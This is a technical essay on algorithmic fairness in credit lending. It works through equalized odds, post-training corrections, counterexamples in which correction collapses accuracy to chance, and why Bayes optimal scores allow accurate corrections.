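*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives a worse case. Two groups are the same size, half of each has Y = 1, and a yes-or-no signal is always right in the first group but wrong 20% of the time in the second. Following the signal gives an overall error rate of 10%. Suppose instead that a rule must satisfy equalized odds using the signal but not the group, and that it approves with probability p after a "yes" and q after a "no". Defaulters (Y = 0) in the first group always produce a "no", so the rule approves them with probability q. It approves defaulters in the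 second group with probability 0.8q + 0.2p. These probabilities are equal only if p = q, so approval cannot depend on the signal, and the error rate rises to 50%.

Van Rooyen's proof applies only to rules that don't use group membership. A derived predictor can use it and do better. It keeps the predictions for the second group and reverses 20% of those for the first, so both groups have an error rate of 20%. That is far better than a coin flip, but the lender achieves it by deliberately making mistakes about people whose outcomes it had predicted perfectly. If the noise had been spread evenly, with 10% wrong answers in each group, the signal would have satisfied equalized odds without correction.

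Whether the correction benefits anyone depends on the baseline and on which outcomes are counted. Compared with the single cutoff of 650, equalized odds raises the share of group 0's repayers who get loans from 50% to 80%. But in this example, all of that gain comes from giving group 0 its own cutoff, which a lender interested only in accuracy would also do.

With the 2003 scores, by contrast, a profit-maximizing lender using separate cutoffs still approved a much lower share of non-defaulters among black applicants than among others. The equalized odds cutoffs lay, on average, between that lender's and those of demographic parity. The correction did not make predictions more accurate for black applicants, but it lowered their cutoff, so the claim that "nobody gains" holds in that study for accuracy but not for access to loans. Access is an imperfect measure of benefit, since a loan that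 ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only vaguely related to what happens to people.

Levelling down also happens in practice. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) used real ads to test a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to even out which groups see ads for opportunities. The system reduced the differences measured under the settlement, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so the ads reached fewer people. Because the settlement does not require equalized odds, the result can't be used to estimate the loss in lending, but it does show that a company can comply with an equality rule by providing less overall.

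*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining equality between groups with a minimum level for each group, which makes it impossible to level down the better-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues also want developers to set minimum acceptable rates for every group and to raise performance for any group that falls below them.

A floor on group 1's accuracy answers the moral objection but can make the correction impossible. If the lender in the example may not let group 1's error rate rise above the present 20%, equalized odds requires a 20% error rate in group 0 as well. No cutoff can achieve that, even with randomization, because the best point on group 0's curve has an error rate of 25%. A lower floor makes the correction possible again, but group 1 then loses as much accuracy as the floor allows. Meeting the 20% limit and equalized odds together would require a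 better score for group 0.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) uses the 2016 correction as a test case for whether satisfying a fairness metric is morally the same as treating people fairly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A lender that tosses coins for group 1 satisfies equalized odds without learning anything new about group 0.

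Hardt and colleagues advise lenders to invest in better features and more data first, and to apply the correction only when that is no longer an option. This advice is hard to reconcile with their argument from incentives. A lender that has run out of ways to improve its score cannot respond to the incentive, so the correction costs the lender money and lowers accuracy for group 1 without leading to better predictions for group 0. The incentive affects lenders that can still improve their scores, through the prospect of having to apply the correction.

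## A predictor that equals the protected attribute

In the lending examples so far, equalized odds reduced the model's accuracy but left it useful. Woodworth and colleagues constructed a population in which the correction leaves the classifier no better than guessing. With the numbers used below, the uncorrected classifier is right 90% of the time, the best any classifier could do, and the corrected one is right half of the time. A simpler rule satisfies equalized odds and is right 80% of the time, but nobody can compute it from the classifier's output.

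### Two noisy copies of the outcome

In this population Y, A and X are each 0 or 1, and a number ε between 0 and 1/4 controls how they are related:

P(Y = 1) = 1/2

P(A = y | Y = y) = 1 − ε, for y = 0 and for y = 1

P(X = y | Y = y) = 1 − 2ε, for y = 0 and for y = 1

X and A are also independent given the outcome Y. Both are noisy copies of Y, and X differs from Y twice as often as A does. Hardt and colleagues suggest that in lending, an applicant's financial activity might, like X, be related to the group only through the outcome.

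With ε = 0.1, A matches the outcome for 90% of people and X matches it for 80%. Among 2,000 people the counts are:

| | Repay | Default | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, X = 1 | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| A = 1, X = 0 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| A = 0, X = 1 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| A = 0, X = 0 | 20 | 720 | 3% |

The people with a chance of repaying above 50% are exactly those with A = 1, so the Bayes optimal classifier outputs A and ignores X. This holds for every ε in the allowed range. When A and X disagree, the odds that A is the one that matches the outcome are

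(1 − ε)·2ε / (ε·(1 − 2ε)) = 2(1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is always more than 2 to 1. For ε = 0.1 the odds are 2.25 to 1, or 180 people against 80. X changes how confident you should be about an applicant, but it never changes the decision.

This classifier misclassifies 200 of 2,000 people, an error rate of 10%. It approves everyone in group 1 and no one in group 0, so the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates each differ by 100 percentage points, the largest possible violation of equalized odds.

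Now suppose the lender predicts X, which gives an error rate of 20%. Because X is independent of A given Y, the rule approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds exactly. No predictor computed from X and A can satisfy equalized odds with fewer errors. Within a group, applicants differ only in X, so the achievable pairs of approval rates for defaulters and repayers form the same quadrilateral for both groups, with corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0.8), (1, 1) and (0.8, 0.2). The lowest-error point is (0.2, 0.8), which both groups reach when the lender predicts X.

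A lender that could retrain the model would get this rule by removing A from the inputs. This works here only because X is independent of A given Y.

### How the correction loses everything

The lender correcting the classifier after training sees only its output and A. The classifier approves everyone in group 1 (900 repayers and 100 defaulters) and refuses everyone in group 0 (100 repayers and 900 defaulters). These counts would be the same if X were pure noise, so no correction based only on them can use X.

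The collapse then follows in four steps:

1. In group 1 every answer is "yes", and the lender keeps each one with probability k₁. Repayers and defaulters therefore have the same chance of approval, and the group's true and false positive rates are both k₁.
2. In group 0 every answer is "no", and the lender changes each one to "yes" with probability u₀. Both rates are u₀.
3. Equalized odds requires the groups to have the same rates, so k₁ = u₀. Call this shared value p.
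4. Everybody now has the same chance p of approval, whatever their group and whether or not they will repay. The final answer carries no information about Y.

Since half the people repay, the error rate is 1/2 for any p. Every correction that satisfies equalized odds therefore makes 1,000 mistakes, compared with 200 for the original classifier and 400 for predicting X. More data would not help, because this result holds even when the lender knows the counts exactly.

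The classifier's output contained only the applicant's group, which the lender already knew. Under equalized odds, the lender cannot use that information, so nothing usable remains in the output.

Woodworth and colleagues show that the same thing happens with hinge loss, the loss that support vector machines minimize. The variables now take the values −1 and 1, the model outputs a number h, and its loss is max(0, 1 − Y·h). An output of the right sign and at least 1 in size costs nothing, while an output of 1 or −1 with the wrong sign costs 2. For an applicant who repays with probability q, the expected loss of an output between −1 and 1 is

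q(1 − h) + (1 − q)(1 + h) = 1 + (1 − 2q)h.

This is a straight line in h, and going beyond 1 or −1 only increases the loss, so the best output is 1 if q is above 1/2 and −1 if q is below. The optimal model uses only these two values, though it could output any number, and they again identify the group. Its loss is 2ε before correction and 1 after. Predicting X has a loss of 4ε, or 0.4 for ε = 0.1. Squared error avoids the problem if the model is unrestricted, because the best output is then the probability itself, from which a correction can recover X. If the model may use only a few features, squared error can fail too.

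### How special the example is

The classifier can equal A even when the groups' repayment rates are closer than 90% and 10%. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) describes a family of populations where this happens. Suppose people with features x repay with probability 1/2 + c(x) in group 1 and 1/2 − c(x) in group 0, where c(x) is any function with values strictly between 0 and 1/2. Everyone in group 1 is then more likely than not to repay and everyone in group 0 is more likely than not to default, so the Bayes optimal classifier outputs A. Woodworth and colleagues' population belongs to this family if we record the feature as whether X agrees with A, with c = 0.47 for people whose X agrees and 0.19 for the rest.

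The values of c can be tiny. If everyone in group 1 repays with a probability between 51% and 55%, and everyone in group 0 with a probability between 45% and 49%, the classifier still outputs A, because no applicant's features are strong enough to move them across the cutoff. Its correction is therefore still trivial. The correction loses less accuracy in this case, since the original classifier was barely better than a coin flip.

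With ε = 0.1, the classifier is 90% accurate in each group because it predicts the group's most common outcome for everyone in it. Checking accuracy by group would therefore not reveal the problem. Checking the difference between the true and false positive rates within each group would, because that difference is zero in both groups.

### The general condition

Suppose there are finitely many groups, each with some repayers and some defaulters. Call the base output informative within a group if it is distributed differently among the group's repayers than among its defaulters. For a yes-or-no output this means that the group's true positive rate t differs from its false positive rate f. Then:

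*An informative correction that satisfies equalized odds exists if and only if the base output is informative within every group.*

The condition is necessary. If the output is uninformative in one group, a derived predictor can't separate repayers from defaulters in that group either, because it uses only the output, the group and coin flips. Its true and false positive rates there are therefore equal. Equalized odds requires every other group to have the same two rates, so they are equal in every group and the correction is trivial.

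The condition is also sufficient. Start with a yes-or-no output. If t is below f in some group, reverse the answers in that group, so that t is above f everywhere. Let d be the smallest difference t − f in any group. It is positive because there are finitely many groups. In each group, change a "no" to a "yes" with probability u and keep a "yes" with probability k, where

u = 1/2 − d/4 − (d/2)·f/(t − f)

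k = u + (d/2)/(t − f).

Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, because d is at most t − f and the rates are at most 1. Substituting them into the formulas for the corrected rates gives every group a false positive rate of 1/2 − d/4 and a true positive rate of 1/2 + d/4. This point is above the diagonal, so the corrected predictor is informative. The same construction works when the base output is a score, once the scores are converted to "yes" or "no". Scores in a chosen set that repayers and defaulters receive with different frequency count as "yes", and the rest count as "no".

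The proof also bounds the difference t − f that the best correction can achieve. A correction multiplies each group's difference by k − u, which is at most 1 in absolute value. Since all groups end up with the same difference, it cannot exceed d, the difference in the group where the yes-or-no output was least informative. The construction achieves d/2, so the best possible difference lies between d/2 and d. In the earlier coin-flip example, the groups started with differences of 0.4 and 0.6, and the best correction gave 4/11, or about 0.36.

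The collapse is therefore gradual. Suppose a model approves 3% of repayers and 1% of defaulters in one group and is nearly perfect in all the others. After correction, no group can have a true positive rate more than two percentage points above its false positive rate. If half of all applicants repay, the corrected model's error rate is at least 49%.

When there are infinitely many groups, as with a protected attribute measured on a continuous scale, the correction can make a predictor useless even if its output is informative in every group. If the differences are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the corrected predictor's difference must be no larger than any of them, so it must be zero.

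### One uninformative group is enough

In the same population, the output can be uninformative in only one group. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender three times as much as a good one earns, so the lender approves only applicants whose chance of repaying is above 75%. With ε = 0.1, only people with A = 1 and X = 1 qualify. In group 1 the decision now follows X, with a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 80%. In group 0 the lender refuses everybody.

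The decision is now informative within group 1, but that does not help, because group 0's rates must still equal each other after any correction, and so must group 1's. The cheapest way to treat everybody alike is to refuse all 2,000 applicants. The uncorrected decisions cost the lender 340 times the profit on one good loan, counting 1 for each of 280 missed repayers and 3 for each of 20 defaulters. In the same units, refusing everybody costs 1,000 and predicting X costs 800, so even here predicting X is the better way to satisfy equalized odds.

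The correction could more plausibly make a predictor useless in this way than because the predictor copies the protected attribute. A strict cutoff and a group with low scores are enough.

A group with uninformative predictions can make the corrected predictor useless, however small the group is. Suppose a lender serves twenty groups and predicts almost perfectly in nineteen of them. The twentieth is 1% of applicants, has no credit files, and always gets a "no". Exact equalized odds across all twenty groups requires the lender to ignore its model for everybody. To avoid this, the lender would have to find information that separates repayers from defaulters in the twentieth group, or give up on equalized odds for that group.

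Correcting for equal opportunity loses much less accuracy in such cases. Take two groups of equal size, with half of each repaying. The model approves 5% of defaulters and 95% of repayers in group 0, and approves everybody in group 1. Under equal opportunity, the lender can leave group 0's decisions unchanged and approve each person in group 1 with probability 95%. The error rates stay at 5% in group 0 and 50% in group 1. Under equalized odds, both groups would have an error rate of 50%. Keeping the accuracy in group 0 leaves the false positive rates very unequal, since the lender approves 95% of the defaulters in group 1 and 5% of those in group 0.

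Under equal opportunity, a correction can thus be informative as long as the output is informative in at least one group. When the classifier equals A, its output is informative in neither group. The true positive rates are then k₁ and u₀, so equalizing them gives everyone the same chance of approval, and the error rate is 50% under equal opportunity as well.

### Tang and Zhang's guarantee

Theorem 6 in Tang and Zhang's paper appears to rule out this collapse. If X is not independent of Y, any non-trivial base predictor that is a function of A and X is supposed to have at least one non-trivial correction that satisfies equalized odds.

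Woodworth and colleagues' population meets both assumptions. X matches the outcome for 80% of people, and a classifier that outputs A is a function of A and X, although it ignores X. The classifier is right 90% of the time, so it is hard to call trivial. It is also non-trivial by the standard in Tang and Zhang's theorem on regression, which treats a prediction as trivial if it is independent of A and X together. Yet every correction of this classifier is either a coin flip or a constant.

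The error is at the start of the proof, where Tang and Zhang infer from the two assumptions that the base predictor is not independent of Y within groups. This does not follow, because X can be related to Y while the predictor does not use X, in which case its output is constant within each group. They then state that, because the predictor is non-trivial, its true and false positive rates differ by at least some fixed positive amount in every group. The theorem needs this condition, but they assume it instead of deriving it. The rest of the argument is correct. The groups' quadrilaterals overlap in a region with positive area, and any point of that region off the diagonal gives an informative correction.

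The theorem is true if "non-trivial" means informative within every group by at least some fixed positive margin. Such a margin always exists when a predictor is informative within each of finitely many groups, but Tang and Zhang also allow continuous protected attributes, so the condition matters. The theorem is false if "non-trivial" means only that the predictor is informative in the population as a whole. Its formula is weaker than its wording and always true, because it requires only that at least one reachable point satisfy equalized odds, which any trivial predictor guarantees.

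One of the paper's own examples is a counterexample to the looser reading. Tang and Zhang compared a deterministic and a randomized method on a simulated population in which everyone in group 0 is more likely than not to be positive and everyone in group 1 is more likely than not to be negative. The Bayes optimal classifier is therefore 1 − A, the protected attribute reversed, and it is right 70% of the time. Their base model was right 71% of the time and had a fairness violation of exactly 1.0 in all ten repetitions, which means it predicted positive for everyone in one group and negative for everyone in the other. Correcting it afterwards would make it right 50% of the time. A rule that used X could satisfy equalized odds and be right 60% of the time, by following X in group 0 and partly randomizing in group 1.

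To study the correction's error when group labels are noisy, Awasthi and colleagues explicitly assume the necessary condition, that the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate in each group. They describe this as a kind of minimal requirement for a useful predictor. When half of each group is positive, the assumption is equivalent to an error rate below 50% in each group, and few models in use would violate it. When the groups' outcomes are lopsided, however, even a classifier with 10% error in each group can violate it.

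### Allowing a small gap

A natural response is to require only approximate equality. Relaxed equalized odds lets true positive rates and false positive rates each differ between groups by up to r. Woodworth and colleagues use a definition of this kind because nobody can verify exact equality from a finite sample.

When the classifier equals A, both of group 1's corrected rates are k₁ and both of group 0's are u₀. The relaxed condition is that k₁ and u₀ differ by at most r. Adding up the mistakes over groups and outcomes gives

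error = 1/2 − (k₁ − u₀)(1 − 2ε)/2,

so the lender should make k₁ exceed u₀ by the full amount r, which gives

error = 1/2 − r(1 − 2ε)/2.

For ε = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the error rate is 48%. Each percentage point of tolerance reduces it by only 0.4 percentage points. To match the 20% error rate of predicting X, the lender would have to allow a gap of 75 percentage points, and a condition that loose would hardly ensure fairness.

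A predictor that could use X would do far better with the same tolerance. It could start from the rule that predicts X, then approve 5% of the people in group 1 with X = 0 and refuse 5% of the people in group 0 with X = 1. Both pairs of rates would then differ by five points, and the error rate would be 19.5%.

Relaxation also helps little when the predictor is uninformative in only one group. After correction, that group's true and false positive rates both equal some value q. Every other group must have a true positive rate of at most q + r and a false positive rate of at least q − r, so its two rates can differ by at most 2r. With r = 0.05, the limit is ten percentage points however accurate the original model was, so the error rate is at least 45% in a group where half the people repay.

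The lender could protect accuracy in the larger groups with a different relaxation, which measures violations by how often each combination of decision, group and outcome occurs in the whole population. A disparity affecting few people would then count for little, so one small group with a constant output would barely constrain the rest. Woodworth and colleagues reject this definition because it leaves small groups unprotected. If the tolerance is ten times the share of the population made up by one group's repayers, a predictor could treat those repayers arbitrarily badly and still pass. Their own definition uses rates within each group and outcome, which protects small groups but also lets one small group make the predictions useless for everyone.

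### When a constant is more accurate anyway

The general condition is about whether an informative correction exists, but the most accurate correction may still be a constant. Suppose 10% of each group is positive, and a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. The model is informative and satisfies equalized odds without any correction, but its error rate is 20%, while answering "no" for everyone has an error rate of 10%. A method that minimizes errors will therefore choose the constant.

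A shared point (f, t) has a lower error rate than "always no" only if t/f is greater than P(Y = 0)/P(Y = 1). In this example t/f is 4, and the ratio would have to exceed 9. This is largely a reason not to judge predictions of rare outcomes by their error rate. If missing a positive is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm, the model is better than "always no", and the correction keeps it.

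Pinzón and colleagues use "non-trivial" in this stricter sense, for predictors that are more accurate than every constant. They prove that for some populations no such predictor satisfies equal opportunity, even if it may use all of X and A. One of their examples, scaled to 800 people, looks like this:

| | People | Repay | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, X = 0 | 300 | 135 | 45% |
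| Group 0, X = 1 | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Group 1, X = 0 | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Group 1, X = 1 | 200 | 160 | 80% |

Approving everybody makes 280 mistakes. The Bayes optimal classifier refuses the 300 people in the top row and makes 250. But this lowers group 0's true positive rate to 36% while group 1's stays at 100%. To restore equal opportunity while refusing those 300 people, the lender would have to refuse about 199 repayers in group 1. Even if it chooses whom to refuse so as to add the fewest mistakes, this adds a net 137, far more than the 30 avoided by refusing the 300. Refusing only some of the 300 is no better, because the mistakes added and the mistakes avoided shrink roughly in proportion. Approving everybody is therefore the most accurate choice that satisfies equal opportunity. Building the constraint into training would not improve on it, so in this population the loss of accuracy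 comes from the fairness condition and not from applying it after training.

Pinzón and colleagues also give a condition that rules this out. If each group contains some people whose chance of repaying is above 50% and some whose chance is below 50%, then some predictor satisfies equal opportunity and is more accurate than every constant predictor. The predictor in their proof starts from the more accurate constant. Where the Bayes optimal classifier disagrees with that constant, the predictor switches to that classifier's answer with a small probability that depends on the group. It needs only that classifier's answer and the group, so a lender could build it as a correction after training. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Woodworth and colleagues' population violates it in both groups, yet predicting X there satisfies equal opportunity with an error rate of 20%, compared with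 50% for any constant.

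## A score that uses the attribute and can still be corrected

The correction fails in Woodworth and colleagues' population because it starts from a yes-or-no prediction. If the lender instead keeps the Bayes optimal score, which is each applicant's chance of repaying given X and A, it can satisfy equalized odds with an error rate of 20%. No predictor that satisfies equalized odds can have a lower error rate in this population.

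### Recovering X from the score

With ε = 0.1 the score has four values. The correction compares it with a cutoff of 0.8 in group 1 and 0.15 in group 0:

| | People | Score | Classifier | Cutoff | Corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, X = 1 | 740 | 0.973 | yes | 0.8 | yes |
| A = 1, X = 0 | 260 | 0.692 | yes | 0.8 | no |
| A = 0, X = 1 | 260 | 0.308 | no | 0.15 | yes |
| A = 0, X = 0 | 740 | 0.027 | no | 0.15 | no |

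The corrected answer is "yes" exactly when X = 1, so the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, without randomization. Any cutoff between a group's two scores works for that group.

The corrected rule refuses 260 people whom the classifier approves and who have a 69% chance of repaying. It also approves 260 people whom the classifier refuses and who have a 31% chance. Each group of 260 adds 100 mistakes, which raises the total from 200 to 400.

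The score depends on A as heavily as the classifier does. Everyone in group 1 scores higher than everyone in group 0, so the score reveals the group. No single cutoff would work for both groups, because a cutoff of 0.8 refuses everyone in group 0 and a cutoff of 0.15 approves everyone in group 1. The classifier is therefore ruined by rounding the score at 1/2, not by depending on A. Rounding merges 0.973 with 0.692 and 0.308 with 0.027, and the difference within each pair was the only information about X in the output.

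The score is easier to follow when written as the odds of repaying. Half of all applicants repay, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Being in group 1 multiplies them by 9, and being in group 0 divides them by 9. X = 1 multiplies them by 4, and X = 0 divides them by 4. The resulting odds are 36 or 2.25 in group 1 and 0.44 or 0.028 in group 0. A lender that knows the group can undo the factor of 9, which leaves odds of 4 or 1/4. These correspond to an 80% or 20% chance of repaying, which is the chance given X alone.

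The lender doesn't need precise scores for this. If a vendor reported only "high" for scores above 0.75, "low" for scores below 0.25 and "medium" for the rest, the lender could approve applicants graded "high" in group 1 and those graded "high" or "medium" in group 0. The result would again equal X. In this population, one extra grade reduces the corrected error rate from 50% to 20%.

### Why the Bayes optimal score is always enough

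Hardt and colleagues prove that this works in every population where the outcome is yes or no. Their result covers any "oblivious" condition, meaning one that depends only on how often each combination of prediction, group and outcome occurs. Equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity are all oblivious. Among all predictors computed from X and A that satisfy such a condition, one with the lowest expected loss can be derived from the Bayes optimal score and A, whatever the loss function.

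For the proof, take any predictor h(X, A) that satisfies the condition, and build a second one from the score and the group:

1. For an applicant in group a with score r, set the file aside and draw a substitute file X′ at random from the people in group a who also have score r.
2. Output h(X′, a), the old predictor's answer for the substitute file.

The new predictor uses only r, a and chance, so it is a derived predictor. It also has the same error rates as the old one. Because the score is the probability of repayment, everybody in group a with score r repays with probability r, whatever else their file contains. Among these people, X is therefore independent of Y. X′ is also independent of Y, since the draw doesn't depend on the applicant's outcome, and it has the same distribution as X. The pairs (X′, Y) and (X, Y) therefore have the same joint distribution. This holds at every score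 in every group, so each combination of prediction, group and outcome has the same probability under both predictors. The new predictor therefore satisfies the same oblivious conditions and has the same expected loss. If the old predictor is the best one that satisfies the condition, the new one is a derived predictor that is just as good.

Suppose 1,000 people in group 1 have a score of 0.7, and 500 of them rent and 500 own their homes. Of these, 350 renters and 350 owners repay. A predictor that approves only the renters approves 350 repayers and 150 defaulters. The redrawn version approves each of the 1,000 people with probability 1/2, so on average it also approves 350 repayers and 150 defaulters.

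The argument does not hold for the classifier that outputs A. Everybody in group 1 gets a "yes", but those with X = 1 repay 97% of the time and those with X = 0 only 69% of the time, so X still helps predict Y once the output and the group are known. If the lender tried to copy the rule "predict X" by redrawing, the copy would approve an applicant whenever the substitute file had X = 1. That would happen with probability 74% in group 1 and 26% in group 0, whether or not the applicant will repay.

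The proof also requires an outcome with only two values. With three values, two files can have the same expected outcome but different probabilities for each value, so a score that gives only the expected outcome isn't enough. The proof would still work if the score gave the probability of every value.

The guarantee does not cover conditions that refer to the features, because redrawing changes which individuals get a "yes". For example, redrawing does not preserve equal approval rates among people with the same education, or similar treatment of similar people.

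Woodworth and colleagues remark that the result extends from squared error to any strictly convex loss, but the loss must also have no kink. For example, adding 0.01h², where h is the model's output, to the hinge loss from the previous section makes the loss strictly convex. The best output is still exactly 1 both for applicants with a 97% chance of repaying and for those with a 69% chance, so the model still reveals only the group. Logistic loss has no kink, and its best output is the logarithm of the odds, from which the lender can calculate the probability.

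Redrawing proves that a good correction exists, but it is a clumsy way to build one. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use a simpler form for equal opportunity, with one cutoff on the score for each group. The cutoffs follow from putting a price λ on the amount by which group 1's true positive rate exceeds group 0's. Approving a person with score r changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2r. It also changes the difference between the true positive rates, in proportion to r divided by the share of the population who are repayers in that person's group. Approval is worthwhile when the total is not positive, which means

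in group 1: r ≥ 1 / (2 − λ/P(Y = 1, A = 1))

in group 0: r ≥ 1 / (2 + λ/P(Y = 1, A = 0)).

With ε = 0.1, the two shares are 0.45 and 0.05. A Lagrange multiplier of 0.3 gives cutoffs of 0.75 and 0.125, which again recover X. So in this population, equal opportunity doesn't allow a lower error rate than equalized odds, even though it is a weaker condition.

Equalized odds adds a second penalty, for the difference in false positive rates. The total is still linear in r, so a cutoff is still enough for any group whose error rates lie on its own ROC curve. If a group must be below its curve, as group 1 was in the earlier credit example, the two penalties make the total zero at every score in that group. The lender is then indifferent about each applicant in the group, so randomizing decisions can bring the group to the required point without further loss.

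Tang and Zhang prove that correcting a classifier never does better than training under the constraint with all features available, and often does worse. This is consistent with the 2016 result that correcting the Bayes optimal score gives the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. In that case, training under the constraint can at most match the corrected predictor.

### When the score is only close to optimal

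Woodworth and colleagues call the guarantee unsatisfying in practice, because no lender can learn the Bayes optimal score exactly from a finite sample. Hardt and colleagues therefore also bound the loss from starting with an approximate score R̂ instead of the optimal score R\*. Their measure of the difference is the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

d(R̂, R\*) = the largest value, over all groups a, outcomes y and cutoffs s, of |P(R̂ > s | A = a, Y = y) − P(R\* > s | A = a, Y = y)|.

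The distance d is the largest difference between the shares of people who pass under the two scores when the same cutoff is applied to both, across all cutoffs and calculated separately for the repayers and defaulters in each group. It lies between 0 and 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the best equalized odds predictor derived from R̂ and A has an expected loss at most 2√2·d (about 2.83·d) above that of the best equalized odds predictor of any kind.

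A short argument gives an even better bound for the error rate. Suppose the best predictor puts both groups at the point (f, t). Applying its cutoffs to R̂ moves each group by at most d in either direction. Predictions for any group can always be made less accurate, so both groups can reach (f + d, t − d) if that point is above the diagonal. If it isn't, a trivial predictor that approves everyone with the same probability, halfway between f and t, does at least as well. Either way, the error rate rises by at most d. For a score at a distance of 0.02, the increase is therefore at most 2 percentage points, compared with 5.7 under the published bound.

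The predictor that outputs A is at the largest possible distance from the Bayes optimal score. At a cutoff of 0.98, it passes everybody in group 1, because it outputs 1 for them, while the optimal score passes nobody, because it is never above 0.973. So d = 1, and the bound allows an excess loss of up to 2.83. That is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1, and the actual excess is 0.3. Relabeling the outputs as 0.9 and 0.1, the groups' repayment rates, reduces the distance only to 0.8.

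The correction can work even when the distance is large. Suppose a vendor divided every optimal score by two. Everybody in group 1 scored above 0.5 before, and nobody would now, so the distance would again be 1. But the lender could halve its cutoffs and lose nothing, because the correction can use new cutoffs, while the bound compares the two scores at the same cutoff.

A small distance doesn't guarantee an accurate result. Hardt and colleagues caution that the corrected predictor is close to the best *fair* predictor, which may be poor or much worse than the original. With ε = 0.1, correcting the optimal score still doubles the error rate. Whether real scores come close to optimal is an empirical question. According to *Classification*, conventional wisdom holds that gradient-boosted decision trees, a common type of model for tabular data, often come close when there are many more rows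 than columns.

### Undoing a shift in the score

Hardt and colleagues give an example in which the score varies continuously. Y and A now take the values −1 and 1, and the groups are the same size. The chance of repaying is

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = 1/(1 + e^(−2a)),

or 88% in group 1 and 12% in group −1. A feature X₂, such as a record of financial activity, equals Y plus noise from a standard normal distribution, so it depends on the group only through the outcome.

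For a person in group a with X₂ = x, the group contributes 2a to the logarithm of the odds of repaying, and the feature contributes 2x. The best score is therefore

R\* = A + X₂,

and the chance of repaying is 1/(1 + e^(−2R\*)). This score violates equalized odds, since repayers have an average score of 2 in group 1 and 0 in group −1. X₂ alone satisfies it.

To approve people with X₂ above some cutoff t, a lender that sees only R\* and A can use

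X₂ > t, which is the same as R\* − A > t, which is the same as R\* > t + A.

The cutoff is t + 1 in group 1 and t − 1 in group −1. Group 1's scores are one point too high because of A, so its cutoff must also be one point higher. The paper prints the cutoff as t − A. That is a sign error, because R\* > t − A means X₂ > t − 2A, which doubles group 1's advantage instead of removing it. With t = 0 the rates are:

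| Rule | Group 1, defaulters approved | Group 1, repayers approved | Group −1, defaulters approved | Group −1, repayers approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R\* > 0 | 50% | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50% | 8.0% |
| R\* > A | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| R\* > −A (printed sign) | 84.1% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 15.9% | 10.1% |

Rounding increases the error rate here too, although the classifier doesn't simply output the group. If the lender sees only whether R\* is above 0, the best correction gives both groups a false positive rate of 33.8% and a true positive rate of 66.2%. The error rate is 33.8%, more than twice what the lender could achieve with the score itself.

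Correcting the score requires no randomization, because the two groups have the same ROC curve and differ only in the cutoff that reaches each point. The curves also match in the ε example, since both groups can reach (0.2, 0.8) with a plain cutoff. Matching curves are no evidence that the uncorrected score is fair, and R\* strongly favors group 1.

A given value of R\* means the same chance of repaying in both groups, a property *Classification* calls sufficiency. X₂ lacks this property, because X₂ = 0 means an 88% chance of repaying in group 1 and a 12% chance in group −1. A lender that approves everybody with X₂ above 0 will therefore refuse some people in group 1 with an 88% chance of repaying and approve some in group −1 with a 12% chance. *Classification* proves that no score can satisfy both sufficiency and equalized odds if repayment rates differ between groups and people with the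 same score in the same group may either repay or default. The Bayes optimal score always has sufficiency, so where repayment rates differ, a good score will usually need correcting before it satisfies equalized odds.

### Two causal stories with the same numbers

Hardt and colleagues then tell a different story that leads to the same data. In the story so far, which one could call the profiling story, the best score adds or subtracts a point for the group itself, or for a feature that stands in for it, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the income story the only feature is X₃, say income. Group 1 is richer on average, and the chance of repaying depends on income alone:

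P(Y = 1 | X₃ = x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

The best score is then X₃, which does not use the group. Hardt and colleagues choose the distribution of income in each group so that X₃ has the same distribution as A + X₂. In group a, this distribution is a mixture of two bell curves centered at a + 1 and a − 1. Each combination of outcome, group, best score and corrected score is then as common in one story as in the other. In the income story, the best score still violates equalized odds, and subtracting A still corrects it.

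Suppose two applicants, one from each group, have a best score of 0.5, which means a 73% chance of repaying. The cutoff is 1 for group 1 and −1 for group −1, so the lender refuses the applicant in group 1 and approves the one in group −1. In the profiling story, their financial records are −0.5 and 1.5, and the lender's decisions follow the records. In the income story, they have the same income and the same chance of repaying, and the lender treats them differently only because of their group. Hardt and colleagues call this "corrective discrimination", compare it to affirmative action, and defend it with the argument from incentives described earlier.

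A test that uses only outputs, groups and outcomes can't distinguish the two stories, so it must pass the best score in both or fail it in both. Adding the features to the data helps little, because a file with the columns A, X₂ and X₃, where X₃ = A + X₂, fits either story. An auditor would have to know what the columns mean and which of them affect repayment. *Classification* draws the same conclusion about statistical criteria in general. A disparity can come from a decision maker's spite or from an inequality that existed before the decision, and the joint distribution doesn't show which.

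Equalized odds can't distinguish the two stories, which matters if unequal error rates are wrong because of how the lender reaches its decisions. If they are wrong because of what happens to creditworthy people, the stories are equally bad, since in both a single cutoff of 0 denies loans to half of group −1's repayers and 2.3% of group 1's.

### Withholding the attribute from the model

One remedy is to train the base predictor without A, so that it cannot simply output the group. This works in the ε population because the classifier then predicts X.

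In the Gaussian profiling story, a lender that drops both A and the language spoken at home is left with X₂, which satisfies equalized odds. In the Gaussian income story, the model never used A, so dropping it changes nothing, and the true positive rates still differ by 48 percentage points.

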